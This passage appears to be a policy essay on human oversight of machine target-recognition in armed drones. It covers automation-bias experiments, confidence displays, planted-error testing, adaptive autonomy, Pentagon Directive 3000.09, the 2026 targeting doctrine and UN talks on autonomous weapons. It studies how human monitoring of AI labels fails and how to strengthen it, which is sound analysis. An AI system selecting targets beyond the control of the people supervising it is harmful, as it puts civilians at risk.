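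The two experiments differ in many ways, and one difference that seems especially relevant to drones is that the students could check the software's calculation against a map of the same conditions. An operator who reads "tracking a person, 87%" has nothing similar to check it against unless the video is clear enough to show the person. Even with a map, showing the reasoning can help people accept good advice more than it helps them reject bad advice, as it did in two earlier experiments from the same research group.

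### Showing how confident the software is

In the study by Tatasciore and colleagues, about half of the students also saw whether the software was "somewhat" or "highly" confident in each recommendation. Seeing this made no overall difference to accuracy. When the software was less confident, students rejected more of the wrong advice but also more of the right advice, and they took longer to decide.

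Suppose software marks 40 proposed attacks as doubtful, and 20 of them are mistakes. An operator who refuses all 40 prevents 20 wrong attacks and 20 correct ones. The operator has become more cautious, but no better at telling a military lorry from a civilian one. That caution may still be worthwhile on a road that civilians use, but an experiment that counts mistaken attacks and mistaken refusals equally would show no benefit.

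Pilots have reacted to low confidence in much the same way. Tatasciore and colleagues describe a study by McGuirl and Sarter of pilots dealing with ice on an aircraft in flight. Those who saw the software's changing confidence were less prone to automation bias than those who knew only its overall reliability. But many reported rejecting any low-confidence advice, even though some of it was correct.

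The exact format in which software shows its certainty may matter less than designers hope. In experiments by Bartlett and McCarley, people judged whether blue or orange dots were more common in an image. Showing them the software's certainty as a rating, as odds or as a percentage did not improve their use of its advice. In other studies, however, alarms with several grades, such as "potentially too high" and "too high", have done better than simple on-off alarms.

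All of this assumes that the software's confidence falls when errors become more likely. Nguyen and colleagues deliberately chose alerts that did not fit this pattern, including some where the software was confident and wrong. A drone operator could face the same problem when the drone flies over unfamiliar ground.

### A second sensor or observer

*Navigating Partial Automation in Firefighting with Drones* (Boonyard, Jouffrais and colleagues, 2025) reports that a coordinator in Thailand found some automatic drone alerts ambiguous. In those cases, the team asks a human pilot to confirm what the data show before acting. One firefighter preferred a call from a person to an automated audio message, which might leave out something important.

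Checking the software's interpretation takes the pilot's time and attention. The pilot may realise that a supposed fire is a sunlit metal roof. But if the pilot and the software rely on the same thermal image, smoke may hide a person from both. A second drone could look from another side or with another sensor, but this would take longer. From 2 kilometres away at 60 km/h, it would need two minutes to arrive.

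Baker, Hinton and colleagues (2026), in *The Timing Dependencies of Trust*, tested how far showing observers the same label leads them to make the same mistakes. Seventeen people in virtual-reality headsets looked down on a dark landscape from a simulated quadcopter. Software coloured a marker red if it judged an object to be a target and blue if not, and participants had 2.5 seconds to give their own answer. When the software was wrong, they answered correctly 50.2 per cent of the time if its label appeared immediately and 61.1 per cent if it appeared about a second later.

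The researchers then combined these answers into simulated teams. With the instant label, teams of eight were right about 74 per cent of the objects the software got wrong, because the label tended to mislead the members about the same objects. With the delayed label, the members' errors were less alike, and teams of eight were right every time.

The perfect score is suspicious, because if eight people each have an independent 61 per cent chance of being right, an ordinary majority vote with ties broken at random is right only about 73 per cent of the time. The simulation also gave weight to response times, which may explain part of the difference, and the delayed label was wrong in only about 15 of 150 trials. The group members never spoke to each other, whereas members of a real crew can persuade each other of something false, as the people watching the convoy in Uruzgan seem to have done.

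Baker and colleagues were mainly interested in using the operator's own brain activity as a second check. They looked for signals suggesting that a participant had recognised an object before following the wrong label. Adding these signals raised the score of eight-person teams with the instant label from 74 to 82 per cent. The researchers did this analysis afterwards and have not yet tried it during a live task.

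### A judgement before the label appears

An operator could look at the image first, record an answer such as "lorry, can't tell whose", and only then see the software's label. The label could not influence that first answer, and any disagreement would be on record.

The delayed label in the virtual-reality experiment gave people a brief chance to do this. But the delayed label was also right 90 per cent of the time, compared with 78 per cent for the instant one, so the delay alone may not explain the better results.

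In *Deciphering Automation Transparency* (Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues, 2025), 142 students chose uncrewed vehicles for 120 missions, half with a recommendation and half without. Recommendations made their choices faster and more accurate, but also made them worse at noticing when other information from the system was wrong. Asking operators for a judgement before showing the recommendation might keep its benefits without making them worse at noticing errors, though the experiment did not test that order.

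Recording a first judgement is not enough. Nguyen and colleagues logged people's decisions before and after they used the explanations, and many abandoned a correct first answer. A stricter rule could block the attack whenever the two answers differ, until someone else has reviewed the case. Nguyen and colleagues recommend features like this, which make people stop and think before deciding, but they did not test any.

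If each first judgement took ten seconds, judging the 244 alerts in the earlier example would take 41 minutes. A crew could save most of that time by making first judgements only on alerts that might lead to an attack.

### Planted errors

A commander normally can't tell how many of the machine's mistakes a crew misses, because nobody has noticed them. One way to find out is to add deliberate mistakes to the machine's output and count how many the crew catches. Airport security services already do something similar by adding pictures of weapons to X-ray images of real luggage.

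Suppose a drone crew reviews 1,000 labels a day, and the software gets one of them wrong. Planting five more errors a day would test the crew on 100 in 20 days. If the crew caught 70, its commander would know that it catches roughly 60 to 80 per cent of errors of that kind. At 15 seconds per planted error, the test would take 75 seconds a day. It would also make errors six times as common, which may help to keep the crew alert.

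The planted errors have to resemble real ones, so whoever designs them must know how the software fails. They should include misses as well as false labels. For example, a tester could remove the software's box around a known vehicle to see whether operators still search the unmarked parts of the picture.

With an armed drone, a planted target could also get someone killed. The test is safest on recorded video. On a live mission, the system would have to block any attack on a planted target without revealing to the operator which targets were planted.

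### Fewer drones per operator

An operator with fewer drones has more time for each picture and fewer interruptions. Suppose each drone raises six alerts an hour at random, and each alert takes 30 seconds to check. The chance that another drone will raise an alert during a check is 14 per cent with 4 drones and 61 per cent with 20.

In the DroneResponse study, a low share of participants watched both videos, even though they had only four drones on the screen and two events to follow. This suggests that such overlaps are harmful. The study did not vary the number of drones, so it doesn't show what the limit should be.

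Limiting the number of alerts per operator might work better than limiting the number of drones, because twenty drones over an empty sea may raise fewer alerts than two over a town. Either limit requires more operators. With a limit of four drones each, a force flying 20 drones needs five operators where it might have used one.

### Lowering autonomy when conditions change

A drone can also hand decisions back to its operator when its software is likely to be wrong. In 2020, Agrawal and colleagues proposed how designers might decide when a rescue drone should request confirmation before following someone. A DroneResponse drone with high autonomy starts tracking a possible victim as soon as its confidence passes a threshold, while one with low autonomy first requests a person's confirmation of the sighting.

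They wrote 17 questions for designers to settle with the people who will use the drones. The questions include what the drone may decide by itself in normal conditions, and which safety concerns or regulations limit this. They also ask whether a person should lower the drone's autonomy during the mission or a fixed rule can do it, and what extra help the operator will need afterwards. Designers can lower autonomy, for example, by withdrawing the drone's permission to track without asking, or by raising the confidence it needs to do so. Raising that threshold need not hide possible victims if the drone still shows the operator its weaker detections.

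Agrawal and colleagues developed the questions from rescue scenarios, with help from firefighters in South Bend, Indiana. They then applied the questions to the case of a burning building, using answers from earlier meetings. They had not yet tested whether the resulting designs helped operators.

*Adaptive Autonomy in Human-on-the-Loop Vision-Based Robotics Systems* (2021) proposes that the system detect when its image recognition has become unreliable, then temporarily lower the drone's autonomy and involve a person more. It would use an estimate of that reliability alongside the confidence score, which can stay high when the input is unfamiliar. The proposal covers only tasks in which people have time to react, which excludes a four-second veto.

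For an armed drone, the same idea could mean switching from a human on the loop to a human in the loop when fog appears.

The extra work would often come at a bad moment. If ten drones flew into fog, all of them might request confirmation at once, and the operator's pictures would be foggy too. Agrawal and colleagues cite research in which frequent changes of autonomy reduced operators' situation awareness, because people had to keep working out what the machines would now do.

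*Extending MAPE-K to support Human-Machine Teaming* (Cleland-Huang, Agrawal and colleagues, 2022) suggests changing the type and number of alerts when an operator's responses slow down. This could prevent overload, but with an armed drone, fewer alerts might also give the operator fewer chances to stop an attack. The paper also warns that people and machines can work against each other. In the crashes of Lion Air Flight 610 and Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302, software acting on a wrong sensor reading repeatedly pushed the aircraft's nose down while the pilots tried to raise it.

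Cleland-Huang, Chambers and colleagues (2024), in *Human-Machine Teaming with small Unmanned Aerial Systems in a MAPE-K Environment*, report using several parts of an expanded version of the group's design in a simulator or with real drones. Separately, Kuru, Worthington and colleagues (2026), in *AITL-WING-HITL*, tested a hand controller that lets one person take over from any of several autonomous drones. They report good cooperation between people and drones. The controller helps once an operator has decided to step in, but an operator who believes a false label has no reason to use it.

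### What training can and cannot supply

Training can teach operators which conditions and objects their software tends to get wrong, such as snow, dust, unfamiliar farm machinery, or an aircraft whose descent resembles a missile's, but the Patriot crews of 2003 had no training of this kind.

Operators can also practise refusing the machine's recommendations. An instructor could show trainees recorded missions with both correct and incorrect recommendations, ask them to accept or refuse each one, and then reveal which were correct. The correct recommendations matter as much as the incorrect ones, because trainees who see only mistakes will learn to refuse everything.

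Needless intervention can also do harm. In *Human-Robot Team Performance Compared to Full Robot Autonomy* (2022), an operator of search-and-rescue robots recalls that people who lacked confidence in the automation took control and damaged robots by making them roll over. Another operator thought newcomers would benefit from watching the robots work alone. That would teach them when not to intervene, but they would also need to watch runs that went wrong.

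The best evidence that education helps is the comparison of West Point cadets with the public, although, as noted earlier, other differences between the groups may explain the result. Kahn and colleagues found that cadets followed wrong advice in 3.9 per cent of cases and the public in 9.0 per cent. The cadets had no similar advantage in accepting correct advice, so what they had learned seems to have helped them more with rejecting bad recommendations than with recognising good ones.

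General expertise may not be enough to help an operator disagree with the machine. Three of the seven experts in the DroneResponse study did research on computer vision for drones, but only two of the seven rejected the imaginary person, so at least one vision researcher must have believed the person was there.

Training can teach operators to notice when the display lacks the information they need, such as what a person only four pixels wide is holding, and to ask for another view or refuse the attack. It can't supply the missing information. A supervisor on the loop also has to practise using the veto when in doubt, instead of waiting for a better picture.

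## Do the rules on human control cover the machine's interpretation?

Rules and proposals on autonomous weapons cover the machine's interpretation mostly indirectly. They specify in some detail who must decide on an attack, but cover the information behind that decision much less. Where they address machine interpretation, they usually do so through testing and training before the attack.

An older rule does address the information itself. Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions (1977) obliges those who plan or decide on an attack, with any weapon, to do everything feasible to verify that the target is not civilian. An operator who approves a label without opening a readily available image could breach this duty. But an operator with four seconds and no image can verify very little, so the law can demand less of someone whose display shows no images. The duty then falls mainly on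 the people who planned the attack and chose the weapon. The United States has not ratified the protocol, though it accepts that its forces must take feasible precautions.

### What the Pentagon's directive requires

The current version of Directive 3000.09, which the Department of Defense issued in January 2023, applies to semi-autonomous and autonomous weapons. Its main rule is that the design of these weapons must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Several more specific requirements support this rule.

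| Requirement | For the decision to attack | For the machine's interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Human judgement | People must be able to exercise an "appropriate" level of it | Nothing explicit |
| Interface | Operators must be able to tell which actions are theirs and how to switch functions on and off | The display must report the system's status, but need not show the evidence for a target |
| Technology and data sources | Nothing explicit | "Relevant personnel" must be able to understand, audit and explain them |
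| Testing | The weapon must finish its attacks within the intended time and area | The software must work in realistic conditions, against an enemy who uses countermeasures |
| Monitoring after fielding | Nothing explicit | The armed service must notice when new surroundings or a changed design call for new tests |
| Training | Operators must learn to exercise judgement over the use of force | Operators must learn the limits of the system's autonomy |

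The interface rule's specific requirements don't cover the evidence for the machine's interpretation, although the rule's purpose of helping operators make "informed and appropriate decisions" suggests that they should. A display could meet every specific requirement and correctly report that the link is good, the battery is full and the drone is tracking target 4, while showing target 4 only as a red square. A strict reviewer might reject that display because the operator's decision would not be informed, but the rule leaves that judgment to the reviewer.

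The rule on data sources goes further, but the "relevant personnel" may be engineers who audit the software months before or after an attack. Such an audit could have exposed the broad criteria that led the Patriot software to classify a descending Tornado as a missile, but it would not have given the crew anything to check in the minute they had.

The directive covers interpretation most fully in its rules on testing. It requires a senior official to oversee the setting of minimum standards of risk and reliability for autonomy in weapons, but gives no figures. The rule on monitoring addresses the problem, described earlier, that software trained on dry ground may fail in snow while its confidence scores stay high.

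Outsiders cannot easily see how well the Pentagon follows such rules. In October 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, published a survey of ten officials, each from a different military AI project. Some of the projects identify targets automatically. According to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), four of the ten said their project's requirements were not aligned with the Pentagon's tenets for responsible AI, and three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the project after deployment. Most had taken at least first steps to follow the tenets, which come from a non-binding memo, and some projects were at an early stage. The survey covered ten of more than 300 projects, too few to show how common the gaps are. But monitoring after deployment is one of the few safeguards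 that could reveal that labels have become less reliable, so it is worrying that three officials did not know whether their projects would have it. The office that helps teach staff about the guidelines had filled three of its ten posts.

The directive excludes unarmed platforms and any system that is not a weapon system. If an unarmed surveillance drone or a platform such as Maven produces the label and a separate armed drone attacks, the software that interpreted the scene may fall outside the directive altogether. Just Security makes a similar point about the war in Iran, where AI already advised on or automated steps before and after aiming and firing a weapon. The directive also excludes munitions that an operator guides by hand, so it might not cover a pilot-flown FPV drone even if software draws boxes on the pilot's video.

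The directive's definition of the accidents it is meant to prevent is also ambiguous when software mislabels a target. An "unintended engagement" is the use of force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not intend to target. Suppose an operator approves an attack on a bus that the software has labelled "military lorry". The operator intended to hit that object, but not to hit a bus. The definition includes unacceptable collateral damage too, so the Pentagon could probably count the bus as unintended under one part of it or the other. If testers instead counted every approved attack as intended, their results would omit the errors that human approval had failed to catch.

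### Who gets the extra review

Three senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development, and three must approve it before fielding. Among other things, they check that the interface is understandable, that operators have adequate training, and that the design accounts for risks to people and objects that are not targets. A substantial change to the algorithms, the operating environment or the kinds of target requires a new review, which can catch a change in how well the software interprets sensor data.

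Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt from the senior review. A drone that searches a district, labels the vehicles, ranks them and recommends one for attack counts as semi-autonomous if it then waits for the operator to select the target. The exemption depends on who makes that selection, so it applies even if the operator has only the drone's label to rely on. The ordinary rules on testing, interfaces and judgement still apply.

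Supervised weapons that defend bases, ships or vehicles against objects are also exempt from the review, and the Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive it in cases of "urgent military need". Human Rights Watch objects to the waiver and to the secrecy around the reviews. A Pentagon spokesperson said in 2019 that no weapon had yet needed a review, and in 2023 an official declined to comment on individual weapons.

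### What the directive does about a lost link

The directive has no separate rule for a lost radio link, but it lists jamming and degraded communications among the causes of failure and requires designers to minimise the probability and consequences of failures. It adds that this does not mean reducing risk to the lowest possible level "by never engaging targets".

Under the most useful provision, a weapon that cannot finish its attack within the time and area its commander intended must break off or get more input from an operator. A drone without a link can't get that input, so it would have to break off. If it loses the link while it is still inside its area and has time left, it may continue, but what it may attack depends on its category. A semi-autonomous drone may attack only what an operator has selected, whereas an autonomous one may go on searching.

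A drone can apply limits of time and area without recognising anything, because it needs only a clock and its own position. These limits therefore still work when the drone mislabels objects, provided that the enemy is not jamming its navigation. They do not help it distinguish a military lorry from a civilian one inside the area.

### Must a person approve every attack?

According to Horowitz (2025) in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, US policy does not require a human in the loop, although many people, including some senior officers, believe it does. Horowitz worked in the Pentagon office that rewrote the directive on autonomous weapons, and he says the office left the phrase out on purpose. The directive also does not prohibit any type of autonomous weapon.

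There is a good case for the rule some people imagine, that a person must approve every attack. Under that rule, a jammed link or an overloaded operator results in missed attacks instead of unreviewed ones, and a particular person is always responsible for the approval. The software may also not be good enough to act alone. Anthropic, an AI company that supplies tools for the Pentagon's classified networks, fell out with the Pentagon over this last point, according to a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, held that the technology was not yet reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons and that people should make the final decision to use force.

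Horowitz replies by pointing to weapons that already exist. US Navy ships have carried the Phalanx, a rapid-firing gun for close defence, since 1980, and ships in the Red Sea have recently used it against Houthi missiles. A person normally controls the gun directly, but the operator switches it to an automatic mode when there are too many incoming missiles or aircraft for a person to handle. A rule requiring approval for each shot would prohibit that mode when the crew most needed it. Similarly, a pilot who fires a radar-guided missile cannot necessarily supervise it until impact, and few people consider such missiles scandalous.

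The directive therefore requires human judgement, which Horowitz describes as an informed human decision before the use of force. A commander can exercise this judgement by authorising a mission, and an operator can do so by launching a missile or switching on an automatic mode. How much judgement is appropriate depends on the weapon, how it might fail, the surroundings and the time available. According to Just Security, the United States told the United Nations in 2016 that it had left the standard flexible for this reason.

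This approach takes some account of machine interpretation. Horowitz's rule of thumb is that autonomous weapons are easier to justify where the battlefield is "cleaner". He can imagine software that reliably recognises enemy ships or bombers, but thinks an autonomous tank would be among the hardest weapons to build and test. He expects even more difficulty with software that has to judge whether a person is a combatant. That order largely follows how hard the sensor data is to interpret, which an approval rule would ignore if it treated a bomber over the ocean and a man with a shovel alike.

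It is unclear what the person has to be "informed" about. In one of Horowitz's examples, a pilot without communications launches a missile that then searches for a target with image-recognition software, and nobody can overrule it. He compares it to today's radar-guided missiles and says the difference is a smarter seeker. But a seeker that can recognise more kinds of object can also select one the pilot knew nothing about. The pilot was informed about the mission, and perhaps about which aircraft were in the area, but not about that target. Human Rights Watch complains that the directive does not define an appropriate level of judgement or specify who determines it. The directive also does not specify how much the person judging has to know.

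American policy on nuclear weapons shows that a rule on human control can also cover the information behind a decision. The 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, as Horowitz quotes it, commits the United States to keeping a human in the loop for any action "critical to informing and executing" a President's decision to start or stop using nuclear weapons. The word "informing" extends the commitment to the warning and analysis that reach the President, as well as the order. Nuclear decisions are so rare and so destructive that a government can assign many people to check what a sensor seems to show. It could not do the same for 1,000 targeting recommendations an hour, but the wording would be easy to adapt for a smaller class of decisions, such as attacks in towns.

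### The tanks that scatter

In Just Security's example of the scattered tanks, the swarm searches for a formation that reconnaissance spotted 20 minutes earlier. Whether the commander's approval covers each tank the software now finds depends on exactly what the commander approved.

The approval could cover only the formation as it was arranged on the road, and so lapse once the tanks disperse. It could also cover the individual vehicles, wherever they go. Reading it to cover any tank of that model in the area conflicts with the directive, because a particular model of tank does not count as a specific target group.

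The second reading seems the most natural, since a commander who orders an attack on ten tanks presumably wants those ten destroyed. But the swarm must then be able to identify them. At 30 km/h a tank can travel 10 km in 20 minutes, so the ten could be anywhere in a circle of about 314 square kilometres. Unless something has kept track of them, software that recognises tanks cannot distinguish them from tanks that were already in the area, and the second reading becomes the third in practice.

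The software also works from different information than the commander had. The commander may have approved the attack after seeing a clear picture of ten tanks in a row, but the software uses new images of single vehicles under trees. Suppose the circle also contains 500 other vehicles, and the software flags 90 per cent of the tanks and 2 per cent of the other vehicles. A swarm that attacked everything it flagged would attack 9 tanks and 10 other vehicles that the commander never saw and would not have approved as targets.

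Mistaking one tank for another might do little harm if every tank in the area belonged to the enemy, but it matters far more when a crew has surrendered or when both sides use the same tanks, as Russia and Ukraine do with several Soviet designs. According to Just Security, it is unclear how to hold the commander who approved the original attack responsible if the swarm then violates the law of war.

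The commander could prevent much of this with a tight limit on time and area, since the directive requires the swarm to break off the attack or ask the operator when it can't keep to those limits. A reconnaissance drone that stayed overhead and tracked each tank would help more, because the approval would then apply to the same vehicles that someone had seen. If it still had a link, the swarm could also send back a new image of each tank and ask for approval again.

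If the approval had lapsed, the swarm would be selecting its own targets as it hunted single tanks, which would make it an autonomous weapon. The directive would still allow the Pentagon to use it after senior review. In practice, it matters more whether a force can avoid that review by describing such a swarm as semi-autonomous.

### A revision due in September and a doctrine from April

President Trump has ordered the Pentagon to revise the directive. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gives it 90 days to issue an update and requires a review every year afterwards. EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) dates the memorandum to 5 June, which put the deadline at 3 September. News searches in early December found no new text, although the Pentagon could have issued one without publishing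 it. Vincent's *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (2026) reports that, under a memo of 30 November, the Pentagon is to give the President a nominee to lead the planned command by 7 January. The milestones in that report do not include the directive.

The presidential memorandum gives some idea of what the revision may contain. It says military AI should be controllable, and defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and "take corrective action as needed". Grounding the other drones after learning that one had hit the wrong lorry would arguably meet this definition, which does not require anyone to check the target first. The memorandum's definition of robustness covers interpretation better, because it calls for a level of performance that holds up even in conditions the system was not intended for,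 which would include the snow and the unfamiliar farm machinery.

In April 2026, the Pentagon approved a new version of its joint targeting doctrine, which governs how US forces choose what to attack, without announcing it. Bloomberg reviewed the unpublished document, and NDTV carries its account. A new chapter on the future contrasts today's "human in the loop" systems, in which a person initiates actions, with "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". It adds that the speed of war and adversaries' progress may require completely autonomous systems.

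"Monitoring" need not include a veto, and a person who can only watch is out of the loop.

Asked about the document, a Pentagon official said that "a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions" and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets by itself. The two statements can both be true, because the doctrine describes the future and the official was describing the present. But having a human in the loop may not mean that a person approves every target. As Horowitz explains, someone always authorises the mission at the operational level, even when a missile chooses its own target.

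The doctrine does discuss the information behind an attack. It warns against over-reliance on AI output without human oversight and holds commanders responsible whatever automated tool they use. It also calls for unambiguous ethical guidelines but does not supply them. It suggests that AI could corroborate data by comparing what several platforms collected, but that helps little if the platforms run the same software, as the two Patriot batteries did.

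Several targeting experts told Bloomberg that software could compare each proposed target with public sources such as Google Maps and refer any anomaly to a person. The idea is appealing after the strike on the school in Minab, because it would give a reviewer a definite reason to look again at one building out of hundreds, using a source largely independent of the military's own data. The check would not help when the target is a vehicle such as a bus, because maps don't show vehicles.

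### Two more years in Geneva

The main international forum for discussing autonomous weapons is the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty whose protocols restrict weapons such as mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Its members have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade. Before their review conference in Geneva in November 2026, a group of government experts agreed on elements for a possible instrument without deciding whether it would be binding, according to News' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026).

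NetNewsLedger's *UN-backed talks extend autonomous weapons discussions without binding rules* (2026) reports that seven countries, including Brazil, Austria and New Zealand, proposed negotiating a binding agreement. The conference, which ended early on 21 November, instead gave the experts a mandate to spend two more years developing an instrument and to recommend what legal force it should have. The mandate says "develop" because some delegations would not accept "negotiate", according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*.

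The convention works by consensus, so any one of its 128 parties can block a decision. Russia led the opposition and used delaying tactics from the first day, according to Antena 3's *Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici*, a Romanian account of The Guardian's reporting. The United States also resisted a binding treaty, but diplomats credited its delegation with looking for a compromise. Britain, France, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Turkey preferred a non-binding agreement. More than 100 states wanted new law. When consensus has failed on other weapons, states have negotiated outside the convention, as they did for the 2008 ban on cluster munitions.

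The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the mandate a significant achievement and said a binding instrument was still possible. According to A News, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) regretted a missed opportunity and pointed to a UN resolution from the month before, in which 163 states had called for negotiations.

States have yet to settle whether the instrument will cover machine interpretation or whether it will be legally binding. The conference's president said that the next two years would clarify which weapons states can prohibit and which they can only regulate. In the meantime, the elements, including any requirements for human supervisors, are not binding, and states can still change them. A binding treaty that required human approval but didn't specify what the human must know would not change the position of the operator with the red square, although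 much of the public argument has been about the word "binding".

### Meaningful human control and the case for a ban

Campaigners usually ask for "meaningful human control", whereas the Pentagon prefers "appropriate" human judgement. Human Rights Watch argues that "control" covers the mental judgement and the physical act needed to prevent harm, so a person who judges well but cannot stop the weapon does not have control. Horowitz objects that "meaningful human control" implies closer supervision than many existing guided weapons get, let alone unguided ones. When the Pentagon deleted several uses of "control" from its directive in 2023, an official told campaigners that the word had raised questions about how it differed from "judgment".

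Neither phrase specifies what the person must be able to see. "Meaningful" could require an operator to understand the target, as its supporters often intend, and so could "appropriate" in a crowded street. Much depends on whether a treaty or directive spells out what the operator must see and understand.

Human Rights Watch wants to ban weapons that by their nature select and attack targets without meaningful human control, ban all autonomous weapons that target people, and regulate other autonomous weapons. The ICRC likewise wants to ban autonomous weapons that target people, along with those whose effects are unpredictable. In *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), Human Rights Watch joined Amnesty International and Stop Killer Robots in urging states to act before such weapons become entrenched in military practice. The UN human rights office has warned that,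 without a ban, armed groups and criminals could increasingly acquire autonomous weapons that target people.

A ban on targeting people would mean the machine no longer had to classify someone as a fighter, which is the hardest interpretation. That classification can depend on what a man is carrying, whether he is surrendering and what he did an hour ago, and a few pixels may show little of this. Even Horowitz, who opposes much of the campaigners' language, considers identifying a fighter far harder than recognising a ship. The ICRC's criterion of unpredictability applies more directly to the machine's interpretation, since a weapon is unpredictable partly because nobody can tell how it will interpret an unfamiliar scene.

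Critics can answer that armed forces that ignore the ban would keep the advantage. Russia, which reportedly already uses a drone that selects its own targets, did the most to block the talks. A state could also break the rule and deny it, because it is often hard to tell from wreckage whether a person or the drone selected the target. These are good reasons to doubt that a treaty would stop every such weapon, but weaker reasons to reject a treaty, because they apply to most limits on weapons.

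A bigger weakness is that the ban would leave some uses of machine interpretation untouched. A weapon that targets only vehicles would still kill the drivers because of a label assigned by software. And a drone that marks a man as a fighter, then waits for an operator to agree by pressing a button, is not an autonomous weapon under these definitions, so its software could make the judgement that the ban is meant to keep away from machines.

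### When control is only formal

On this view, a person who cannot check the machine has only formal control, because they approve the decision but the software's interpretation determines the result. The crew that shot down the Tornado had the authority to hold fire but almost no way to discover why they should. Rules based only on who approved an attack can also wrongly blame an operator who could not have detected the error, instead of those who chose the software and the time limit.

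Armed forces can reasonably reply that soldiers have always acted on information they could not verify. An artillery crew firing at coordinates, for example, does not see the target. By this reasoning, a commander who may trust a trained scout may also trust well-tested software. Requiring soldiers to verify every target personally would rule out much of ordinary warfare, including the use of some weapons that are more accurate than those they replaced.

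Testing can replace a personal check when the conditions of the attack resemble those of the test. A force that has measured its software's errors may reasonably let an operator approve a label without checking it personally when the drone is over an army on the move. The same label is usually wrong in a quiet district, as the earlier example showed, and the commander can't question the software about it as they could question a scout about a sighting.

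Formal approval still guards against some mistakes other than misidentification. An operator who can't tell whether the software has found a tank may still know that a ceasefire begins in ten minutes or that a friendly convoy is due on that road, and refuse for that reason.

A revised directive could deal with the problem without requiring a human in the loop. It could limit the exemption from senior review to weapons whose operators can check what the software has identified, and treat the rest as autonomous, even if a person approves each attack. The drone that sends a red square and waits for a click would then need the same review as one that attacks by itself. More weapons would need review, and a force at war would dislike the delay. But Horowitz describes the review as a simple checklist based on existing rules, so the added burden should be modest for a weapon that works.
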